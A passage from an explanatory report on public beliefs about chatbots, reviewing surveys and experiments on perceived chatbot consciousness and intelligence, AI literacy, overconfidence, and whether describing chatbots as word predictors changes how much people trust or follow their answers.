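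The belief that chatbots look up answers in a database is now partly true of chatbots that search the web. It is still wrong to think they copy the answer out, because they compose it from what they find and may misreport it. A poll that repeated Searchlight's question today would need to distinguish looking up information from copying out an answer.

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to place "unwarranted trust" in the output. This is plausible, but the poll didn't show anyone a wrong answer to see who would accept it, and some people who believe in the database may distrust whoever filled it.

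### Consciousness and feelings

The best-known survey of whether people think chatbots have experiences is now three years old. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2023) asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, and whether it could plan, reason and feel emotions. Two-thirds thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think so.

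"Some degree" of consciousness includes any answer above the lowest on the scale. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a later study that reused the scale, describes it as running from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". A person who answers 10 because they can't rule out consciousness falls into this group, even though they haven't said that ChatGPT is conscious. The two-thirds figure is better evidence that few people were certain ChatGPT felt nothing than that most people thought it had an inner life.

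Using chatbots could lead people to believe they have minds, or the belief could lead to more use. Conversation might persuade people that a chatbot has a mind, as Colombatto suggests, or people who already see a mind in it might enjoy talking to it more and so use it more. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

A more recent question got a far lower figure. In January 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University surveyed 500 American users of LLMs, and 11% said that the model seemed to express sadness. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later survey covered only users and asked about one emotion and how the model seemed. A user could say yes while believing that the sadness was an imitation, or say no because the chatbot is always cheerful. The two surveys therefore can't show whether belief in chatbot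 feelings fell between 2023 and 2025, or whether the message "it does not feel" has reached the public.

### What people expect AI to do

Most Americans evidently expect a good deal from chatbots, whereas people who had accepted that chatbots are mere autocomplete would presumably expect little. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions.

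According to the summary, the two groups also saw AI's present abilities in much the same way but disagreed about its future. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Over half of the staff thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

Anthropic's staff have a stake in rapid AI progress because their company's value depends on it, and their experience of AI at work differs from most people's. Even among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of staff but only 26% of other adults said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. The adults' own answer matters more here than the comparison with staff. Nearly two in five Americans expect a machine to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within about four years, which is hard to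 reconcile with the idea that it only predicts likely words.

Americans' most common fears about AI also make sense only if it can do useful work. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. The second most common fear, at 56%, was cognitive dependency, or people coming to rely on AI for their thinking.

Only a minority of people in the United States therefore seem to dismiss AI as too limited to matter. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national poll from the same Elon University centre, comes closest to measuring this view. It found that in May 2026, 16% of adults expected AI would never significantly affect them. Some of these people may think little of the technology, while others may be retired or content to live without it.

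### Use and scepticism side by side

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has the most careful figures on who uses chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and that about a quarter use them every day.

In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the surveys probably understate the growth in chatbot use.

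When Pew asked people in an open-ended question for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines. The 3% doesn't contradict the 45% in Searchlight's poll, since a person can see chatbots as distinct from search engines and still think they look up their answers.

People have not become more optimistic about AI as they have used it more. In the same Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on them personally, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Pessimism was highest in the age group that uses chatbots most.

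| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |

Repeated surveys show Americans using AI more without becoming less wary of it. SurveyMonkey found that the share using AI daily or weekly rose from 24% to 33% in the year to late 2025, while the share concerned about it rose from 27% to 33%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Sentiment was still negative in October 2026, when *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a score of 42 out of 100 on an index based on more than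 7,300 adults.

In August 2025, two-thirds of Americans told the polling firm Civiqs that they didn't trust AI to be safe. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and a lack of control and regulation. Only the first has much to do with how a chatbot produces text, and people can discover it from one bad answer. They would worry just as much about the other two if chatbots understood everything they wrote. This distrust therefore shouldn't be attributed to people being told that chatbots "just predict words".

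People's expectations of AI also depend on what it is used for. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research, but only 17% expected it to help mental health and well-being. A single question about trust in "AI" averages over these differences, so it is a poor guide to whether someone will believe a chatbot's medical advice, which 42% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey ask for.

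Doubts about accuracy seem to keep some people from using chatbots. Among adults who don't use them, 45% (about 23% of all adults) told Pew that a major reason was not trusting chatbots to give accurate information. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) were more common reasons, and many people gave several.

### Outside the United States

All of these figures are American and may not hold elsewhere. The largest international source is a set of interviews from December 2025, when Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and worries. People from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes hope and alarm as coexisting within each person, not dividing people into camps. A lawyer in Israel, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability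 to read them unaided. This fits the American pattern of use and concern rising together, although everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude and was willing to confide in an AI.

In CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, a smaller interview study, users in both India and the United States liked chatbots' encouragement and upbeat tone, and several appreciated that a chatbot never judges them. These are the humanlike cues that Abercrombie and colleagues expected to make anthropomorphism hard to correct. But interviews with volunteers can't show what share of Indians, or of any other population, thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers or has feelings. The 45% and 28% from Searchlight's poll may not apply in countries where people first used chatbots at a different time, in a different language and amid different public arguments about them.

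### What people can't report about themselves

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots vary widely. In August 2025, about 30% of Searchlight's respondents said they used chatbots at least sometimes. A few weeks later, Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 59% had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% ever used chatbots, and Rainie and Anderson found in May that 65% had used an LLM in the past week. Anyone who used one in the past week also counts as ever using one, so wording alone can't explain why the past-week figure is higher. Use may have grown between February and May, but the surveys also reached different people. Pew recruits its panel by post from random addresses and interviews some members by phone. A poll that reaches mainly keen internet users would find more chatbot users.

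Researchers can avoid errors from forgetting or exaggeration by recording what people do. Pew Research Center (2025) obtained the addresses from about 2.5 million web page visits by its respondents in March 2025 and searched the pages for mentions of AI. This method covers only web browsers on tracked devices, so it misses conversations in phone apps. It also can't show whether people believed the pages they opened.

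Participants in online surveys about chatbots may also use a chatbot to answer the questions. Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's explanation of how it works will look much better informed than they are. Janet Xu had heard that some written survey answers looked suspicious because they had fewer typos and were unusually nice. She and two colleagues surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Nearly a third said they had used LLMs in some of their survey work, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

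Over-reliance is especially hard for people to report because they can count only the mistakes they have discovered. In the 2025 Elon survey, 23% of LLM users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. A user who accepted an invented fact and never learned the truth would honestly answer no, and the people who check least are the least likely to find out. If being told that chatbots "just predict words" made users check more, they would discover more of their mistakes, so the figure could rise even as they became better at rejecting wrong answers.

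## How beliefs about chatbots relate to following their advice

To find out whether people who think highly of a chatbot follow its advice more often, researchers have to measure beliefs and behaviour in the same people, which opinion surveys don't do. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults what kind of mind ChatGPT had and gave them advice under ChatGPT's name. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed the advice more often, while people who credited it with more feeling followed the advice slightly less often.

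### Forty questions about population

The participants each answered 40 questions online in July and August 2024, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

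The advice conflicted with the participant's answer on 39% of the 40 questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. This rate, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the "switch fraction", counts switches to right and wrong answers equally.

The advice was about as accurate as the participants, so someone who always switched would have scored about the same as someone who never did. Participants' accuracy rose slightly to 63.1%, but the rise could easily be due to chance. These averages imply that participants switched in roughly 60% of the conflicts where the advice was right and 57% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad.

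Participants didn't become more suspicious over time, either. When the advice conflicted with their answer, they switched 57% of the time in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20, although more than a third of the advice was wrong. But the only feedback they received was on whether they remembered ChatGPT's previous choice, so they never learned which advice was wrong. In ordinary use, users discover some errors, such as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and they find the shop closed.

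### Intelligence and experience as predictors

Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after they answered the population questions. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The ratings fell into these two groups, as the researchers had expected. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

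Colombatto and colleagues then estimated how each belief related to switching while taking the other into account. Each extra point in people's ratings of the chatbot's intelligence went with 0.31 percentage points more switching. Someone who rated its intelligence 25 points higher than another person did (one standard deviation) would switch about 8 percentage points more often. The link with experience was negative but less certain. Its confidence interval ran from almost zero to a substantial effect, and the researchers describe the link as weak.

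They suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs that a system is reliable, but might see a machine with emotions as volatile or biased. That is plausible for advice about population figures, but it might not hold for advice about a failing marriage, where a person could see the ability to feel emotions as a qualification.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, an experiment in which 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Competence predicted trust but not how human the chatbot seemed. Emotional empathy mainly predicted how people felt about their relationship with the chatbot. But warmth, meaning friendliness, predicted both trust and how human the chatbot seemed. A friendly manner may therefore win trust even from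 people who don't believe that the chatbot feels anything. The experiment measured the impressions people reported, so it doesn't show which chatbots' advice they would have followed.

### Stated trust and behaviour disagree about consciousness

Participants in the population study also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious and how much they trusted its advice. The table shows how the consciousness rating correlated with trust and with behaviour. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

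| Measure | Correlation with the consciousness rating |
|---|---|
| Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |
| Stated trust in its advice on the population questions | 0.11 |
| Switching to its advice | −0.10 |

All three correlations are weak. Even in the largest, the consciousness rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in stated trust. The analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link between consciousness ratings and switching, but was inconclusive about whether the slight negative link was real.

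Still, a study that measured only trust would have suggested that people who think ChatGPT is conscious are more willing to follow its advice. Stated trust in the advice on this task did correlate with switching, at 0.58, but that leaves about two thirds of the variation in switching unexplained, so a belief could go with more trust but no more switching.

These results also qualify the 2023 survey in which people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. In this study, how often people used chatbots had no clear link with their consciousness ratings once the researchers accounted for their use of other kinds of AI. But people who often used companion apps such as Replika gave higher ratings and were less likely to take the advice.

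### "It does not feel" and "it does not understand"

In this study, people who attributed less experience to chatbots took slightly more advice, so telling people that a chatbot does not feel is unlikely to make them warier of its factual answers. The message also can't lower these beliefs much, because the average experience rating was already 12 out of 100 and 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating for consciousness. It may still matter for people who are attached to a chatbot.

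Saying that a chatbot "does not understand" challenges the belief that it is intelligent, which was the belief associated with following factual advice. The average intelligence rating was 59, so ratings could fall a long way. It is less clear which belief "it predicts words" would change, because a listener might conclude that the chatbot is less intelligent, that it feels nothing, both or neither. The researchers didn't ask participants how they thought ChatGPT worked.

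If the link between intelligence ratings and switching is entirely causal, a message that lowers the rating by 10 points would reduce switching by about 3 percentage points. People varied so much in how often they switched that an experiment would need roughly 2,000 participants per group to detect this change reliably. The change also might not be an improvement, because the correlation gives no reason to think that people would reject mainly the wrong advice.

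### Why changing the belief might not change the behaviour

The link between calling ChatGPT intelligent and taking its advice may not be causal. Someone who has had a year of good answers from ChatGPT at work might do both. A lecture could persuade this person that "intelligent" is the wrong word for a language model, but they would still have the year of good answers as a reason to take its advice. A participant who knows little geography might accept advice from anyone and also be impressed when ChatGPT gives a population for Colombia. If their opinion of ChatGPT fell, they would still know little geography and might still accept its advice.

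Taking a lot of advice could also lead people to decide that the chatbot must be clever. Participants did the two tasks in random order, which allows a partial check. Intelligence ratings averaged 60 among people who had already received the advice and 58 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice task therefore probably didn't produce the ratings, though participants' earlier use of ChatGPT might have.

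Experiments can avoid these problems by randomly varying how a chatbot is described to people or who gets a lesson on how it works. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly varied the description.

### Do people who know more use AI less?

People who explain that chatbots predict words are also trying to teach something about AI, so it matters how people who already know a lot about it behave. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. In the same paper, all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

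The researchers found the opposite in most of their seven studies. They gave participants multiple-choice tests of AI knowledge, except in the first study, which compared countries by their residents' AI skills, jobs and training. The correlations below come from the test statistics they reported. A negative number means people, or countries, with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI.

| Study | Sample | Measure of willingness | Correlation with AI literacy |
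|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of residents agreeing with favourable statements about AI products | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Likelihood of using a text generator for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with favourable statements about AI products | −0.07 |
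| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The correlation between countries is large, but it is weak evidence about individuals. Countries with many AI specialists also tend to be richer and better educated, and the estimated effect shrank by about 40% after the researchers adjusted for human development. Among individuals, the links are small to moderate. In Study 4, a person who scored one standard deviation above the average got about nine more answers right out of 25 than a person who scored one standard deviation below it, and their preference for AI differed by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, the equivalent difference in preference was only about 0.2 points.

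Tully and colleagues explain the link by how magical AI seems to people, as Weizenbaum's remark about ELIZA would suggest. People who know about training data and pattern matching can see how a program might write a funny story without a sense of humour, and are less awed by it. In Study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements like "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and these perceptions statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to use AI. Study 5 added awe as a step between seeing AI as magical and wanting to use it.

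People with lower AI literacy scores were keener on AI, but not because they thought it more capable. In Study 5, they rated its abilities lower than people with higher scores did and feared its effects on humanity more. In a follow-up to Study 6, a separate group of 203 people rated how capable AI was of the same 26 tasks, and their ratings did not clearly differ by literacy.

The magic explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers measured people's awe rather than varying it. The closest they came to a direct test was a supplementary study of 1,032 US adults, which randomly described AI-written music as either enchanting and magical or practical and efficient. The description made almost no difference to whether people would use AI to write a friend's birthday song. The link with literacy was a little stronger among people given the magical description, but the difference could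 have been due to chance.

### Tasks where the link weakens or reverses

If awe drives the link, the link should be weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In Study 6, it was weaker for tasks that people considered objective or less reliant on distinctly human attributes, such as feelings or a sense of humour.

Study 7 tested this directly with 1,006 members of a consumer panel. Half considered ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial or counselling a dying patient. The rest considered ten tasks from the same fields that seem to need those qualities less, such as checking sources for a news outlet or analysing medical test results. Each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first set of tasks and 0.08 points higher for the second.

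So people who knew more about AI were more willing to give it factual and analytical work. This also helps reconcile the two lines of research. Believing that a chatbot is intelligent may matter when people ask it a factual question, such as which country is larger, while awe may matter more when they want something creative, such as a poem. A speaker who makes chatbots seem less magical could therefore reduce people's interest in using them for creative work without making people more careful about the factual answers they get.

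The literacy tests covered much more than chatbots. They included questions on which languages programmers use for robots, where "the cloud" stores data and what training data are for, but none on whether a chatbot predicts words. Scores in Study 3 also correlated with general knowledge (0.51), although the link with AI use held after the researchers adjusted for it. The results are therefore about people who are broadly well informed about AI, many of whom may never have been told that chatbots "just predict words".

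The link between literacy and use is also less clear for chatbots than for AI products in general. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from Study 3, which had averaged people's use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with their use of image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For the four kinds of tool other than writing assistants, each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with about a third lower odds of having used them. For writing assistants, there was no clear link after adjusting for age, income and a few other traits, although one did appear with the original study's adjustments.

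Study 2 is better evidence about chatbots because undergraduates saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing before being asked about using such a tool for their assignments. Students with lower literacy scores were more willing to use one, but 42% of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis because failing the check was related to literacy scores. Removing the students who failed didn't change whether the result was statistically significant.

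Tully and colleagues didn't measure how people treated right and wrong answers, so even Study 2's findings on willingness to use AI don't show over-reliance. Tully and colleagues also leave open whether teaching people about AI would change their willingness to use it.

### Knowledge and overconfidence

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, a team led by Aalto University in Finland, studied how well people judge their own work with a chatbot. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. Participants got 13.0 problems right on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier group who had worked alone, but on average they thought they had got 16.5 right.

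People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly didn't score any better, but they overestimated their scores more (correlation 0.21). The correlation was nearly the same (0.20) in a second experiment with 245 people using ChatGPT, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The researchers warn that the correlation is small, and it accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation.

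The second experiment also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants said how confident they were in each answer, and the researchers calculated how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. The average participant scored 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who claimed more technical understanding tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.21). This link was weaker in the first experiment and could have been due to chance.

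Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge and so may have picked out people who think well of themselves in general. Such people would overrate both their understanding of AI and their score on a logic test. The second experiment included 207 people who worked without AI, but the researchers didn't give them the literacy questionnaire, so we can't tell whether people who claim to understand AI would have been just as overconfident without it.

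The unaided group's results also cast doubt on the university's headline. People in that group overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for people using ChatGPT. People using AI overestimated more only in the first experiment, where the comparison group came from an earlier study.

People's ratings of their own knowledge don't always predict how they use a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of an LLM in a science task nor how well they did. The Aalto correlation is based on self-ratings, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, so the findings don't contradict each other. Someone could score badly on the test but highly on the Aalto questionnaire, and might be both awed by AI and overconfident.

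Overestimating one's score is also different from over-reliance. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 on these problems, slightly more than the people using it in either experiment, so someone who copied all its answers, including the wrong ones, would have beaten the average participant. Many participants came close to doing this. Aalto University reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem and often just pasted in the question.

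### How knowledge could do both

Real knowledge could still reduce awe and raise overconfidence at the same time. Someone who learns that a chatbot builds its answers from likely next words may stop seeing a correct solution to a logic problem as magic. Knowing how the chatbot works and that it makes mistakes, they may also feel more able to supervise it, even though they are no better at checking its answers. To find the mistake in a particular solution, they have to follow the argument, and knowing about word prediction doesn't help with that.

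A chatbot's fluent explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand a problem more deeply than they do. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that the researchers gave this "illusion of explanatory depth" as one possible reason users overestimate their competence. The illusion could affect anyone, but people who expect to catch errors may be especially likely to take the feeling of understanding as a sign that they have checked the answer.

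Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI changes how people respond to warnings about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people read about the risks of using LLMs for health information. Those who scored higher on a test of AI literacy became more confident in their decisions about when to rely on AI, while those who scored lower lost more trust without a matching change in confidence. The added confidence is useful only if the higher scorers also made better decisions.

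## Experiments that change how a chatbot is described

These experiments randomly assign people to hear different descriptions of a system, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards comes from the description. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* is the closest test of "it just predicts words". In its two experiments, Allison Chen of Princeton University and colleagues studied a total of 1,074 Americans. A video about word prediction made people warier of self-contradictory answers, but it didn't lower their opinion of what LLMs can do or make them agree less often with a chatbot's answers overall.

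### Three videos about the same technology

Chen and colleagues made three videos of under five minutes each, with the same narrator and much the same introduction, conclusion and account of how LLMs learn from text. Each video also had a section of its own:

- The machine video explained word prediction. The narrator says that LLMs "simply predict what word comes next", and works through the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might complete with "beach" or "mountains".
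- The tool video listed uses, such as summarizing text and practising for interviews, and gave tips on wording a request.
- The companion video presented LLMs as social partners. The narrator says that talking to one is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

A fourth group watched no video.

The videos follow Dennett's three stances. The researchers matched the machine video to the physical stance, but it fits the design stance better because the narrator explains probabilities and word selection rather than chips and currents.

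The machine video is milder than many deflationary messages. The narrator never says that LLMs don't understand or feel, and never warns that they make things up. One stage of the process is even called "context understanding", and the narrator compares it to how viewers would complete the sentence about summer. The video therefore tests the claim about mechanism almost in isolation. Its results don't show what would happen if a speaker added "and it understands nothing" or "so check its answers".

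### What viewers believed and felt

In November 2024, 470 American adults who said they knew little about AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The cognitive group roughly matches attributing intelligence to LLMs, and the emotional group roughly matches attributing experience to them, although the emotional group also included free will and holding beliefs.

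| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like LLMs are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised people's ratings, but the machine video didn't lower them compared with watching no video. Ratings of emotional capacities were again already too low to fall much. That doesn't explain the cognitive ratings, which could have dropped by more than three points. Perhaps these viewers already thought of LLMs as machines, or saw no conflict between predicting words and being able to reason. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller drop. But they found the same pattern when they repeated the test with new participants nine months later.

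Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of LLMs' capacities. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 4.95 among viewers and 4.47 among people who watched no video, although the two groups' average ratings hardly differed.

The machine video also made people like LLMs more. Viewers rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 in the group without a video. They were also more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). These results suggest that the word-prediction message doesn't put people off chatbots, but the higher ratings may have little to do with word prediction. People often warm to a subject after a clear, friendly lesson about it, and the comparison group had no lesson at all. A video on how search engines work would have made a better comparison.

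Viewers of the companion video credited LLMs with the most intelligence, but they reported less trust in the results than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). The machine group and the group without a video fell in between. Some of the gap could come from how the videos end. The tool video ends with the need to know how to "obtain reliable information" from LLMs, and the companion video ends with the need to know "when we can trust them". A few minutes later, both groups rated how far they agreed with "I trust the results from LLMs". The gap might also mean that people trust a tool more than a friend for factual work, but the closing words are a simpler explanation.

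### Right answers, wrong answers and contradictions

For the second experiment, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 adults who used LLMs no more than once or twice a week. Participants answered eight hard two-option factual questions, such as whether food takes about 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. With each question they saw an answer of roughly 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot, which the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

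Theta's answers were either right or wrong and either consistent or self-contradictory, and each participant saw two answers of each of the four combinations. According to one self-contradictory answer, people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, the government has completely banned diving there, and licensed companies take divers to see the ruins.

The videos did not clearly change how often people agreed with Theta overall. Agreement was 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. A difference between the groups appeared only when the researchers separated consistent answers from contradictory ones.

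| Theta's answers | Agreement, all groups | Agreement, machine group |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 87% |
| Self-contradictory | 62% | 57% |
| All answers | 75% | 75% |

The 62% includes the machine group, so agreement with contradictory answers in the other three groups must have been about 64%. People who had watched the machine video were therefore roughly 7 percentage points less likely to agree with an answer that contradicted itself. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody has yet repeated it. The effect makes sense, because someone who has just learned that a model picks its words one after another has a reason to expect that the end of an answer may not fit the beginning.

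But noticing contradictions didn't help people get the questions right. Across all groups, participants chose the correct option 45% of the time, whether Theta's answer was consistent or not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had made half of the contradictory answers right and half wrong, so a contradiction was no clue to the correct option. They didn't report accuracy separately for each video, so the machine group's extra caution is not evidence that the group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones or at relying on Theta only when it was right.

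Discrimination was negative in the experiment as a whole. Participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, although the 9-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers had picked questions whose answers few people know, and they suggest that participants' own mistaken hunches may have matched the wrong answers. Participants didn't record their own answers before seeing Theta's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of such hunches from reliance on the chatbot.

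With ordinary chatbots, the machine group's caution might help, because an answer that contradicts itself is presumably more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones contain a contradiction (invented figures). If acceptance of contradictory answers fell by 7 percentage points, overall acceptance would fall by 0.14 points for right answers and 1.4 points for wrong ones, improving discrimination by about 1.3 points. The video would not help with the other 80% of wrong answers, which contain no contradiction.

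### Why beliefs moved and behaviour didn't

The companion video clearly changed what people believed about LLMs, but those people didn't agree with Theta more often, perhaps because such beliefs have only a small influence on agreement. Participants who gave higher cognitive ratings did agree with Theta more, as in the population study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, but the link was modest. For someone who agrees 75% of the time, one extra point on the seven-point cognitive scale went with about 3 percentage points more agreement. Emotional ratings made no clear difference.

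The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. Even if the whole link between these ratings and agreement were causal, that would increase agreement by only about 1.5 points. The experiment couldn't detect an effect this small, because the estimates for each group are uncertain by around 5 points in either direction. Descriptions might therefore still affect behaviour a little through beliefs, but the results make a large effect unlikely, at least for short factual questions where the participant has nothing at stake.

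### Taking the human-like words out

A speaker can also play down a system without explaining how it works, by avoiding words such as "knows" and "decides". Several of the critics who recommend this expect human-like language to make people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Emily Bender, tested this with 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* and found no overall difference in trust between descriptions with and without such language.

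The team invented 16 AI products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two systems for legal work. For each product, they wrote a human-like description and a plain one, both under 80 words. They used four kinds of human-like wording:

| Kind of wording | Human-like description | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | A restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" | It "creates a model of your dining inclinations" |
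| Acting independently | A self-driving bus "picks the best and safest routes" | Software calculates the routes from traffic data |
| Biology | Court software has a "brain" with "digital neurons" | It has a "CPU" with "algorithms" |
| Communicating | A language app "will speak back to you" | It "will output speech to you" |

In each pair of products, participants saw one, chosen at random, described in human-like words and the other in plain words. They then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. In two rounds of the study, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%) for their own use, and also 51% of the time for better output. If each choice counts as independent, the margin of error on these figures is about 1.4 percentage points, so any overall effect of the wording must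 be small. People's education and knowledge of computers made no clear difference.

Recommendation apps and personal assistants were exceptions. In the combined results for personal use, people chose the human-like wording for these products about 56% of the time. For example, when a restaurant app had the human-like description and its rival, a share-trading app, had the plain one, 70% chose the restaurant app. When the descriptions were swapped, 58% did. The preference for human-like descriptions of assistants appeared in both rounds, even though the researchers used words for thinking in one and words for independent action in the other.

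The result for military drones was the opposite. In the first round, people chose the drone with the human-like description only 43% of the time, perhaps because they don't want a weapon that seems to act on its own. The second round replaced words for independent action with biological metaphors, and the preference for the other drone disappeared.

Inie and colleagues also report a split between two legal products. People seemed to prefer the plain description of Judy, which informs juries, but the human-like description of JurisDecide, which helps lawyers. This pattern probably arose because more people saw the human-like description of JurisDecide than the plain one. In the first round, 177 people saw the human-like JurisDecide beside the plain Judy, while 138 saw the reverse. 88 of the 177 (50%) chose JurisDecide when its description was human-like, and 78 of the 138 (57%) chose it when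 its description was plain.

Participants' comments show that plain wording can mislead people too. In the plain description of an email assistant, "automatic pattern matching" replaced "artificial intelligence". One participant wrote that they would trust this product with their data "more than any AI", not realizing it was AI. Another thought that software with "weighted networks" didn't use neural networks and so would probably be more accurate. People who dislike AI may trust a system more when it isn't called AI. This is the opposite of what critics of human-like language hope for, and it could partly offset any fall in trust among other readers.

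The experiment measured only which of two short advertisements people chose, with no working products to try or answers to check. Many people's reasons had nothing to do with wording. Some chose the restaurant app because a bad meal costs less than a bad investment, and one would rather let AI transport goods than people. Some distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one. Because people had to choose one, the experiment can't show how much they would have trusted either.

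### When "computer" sounds like a recommendation

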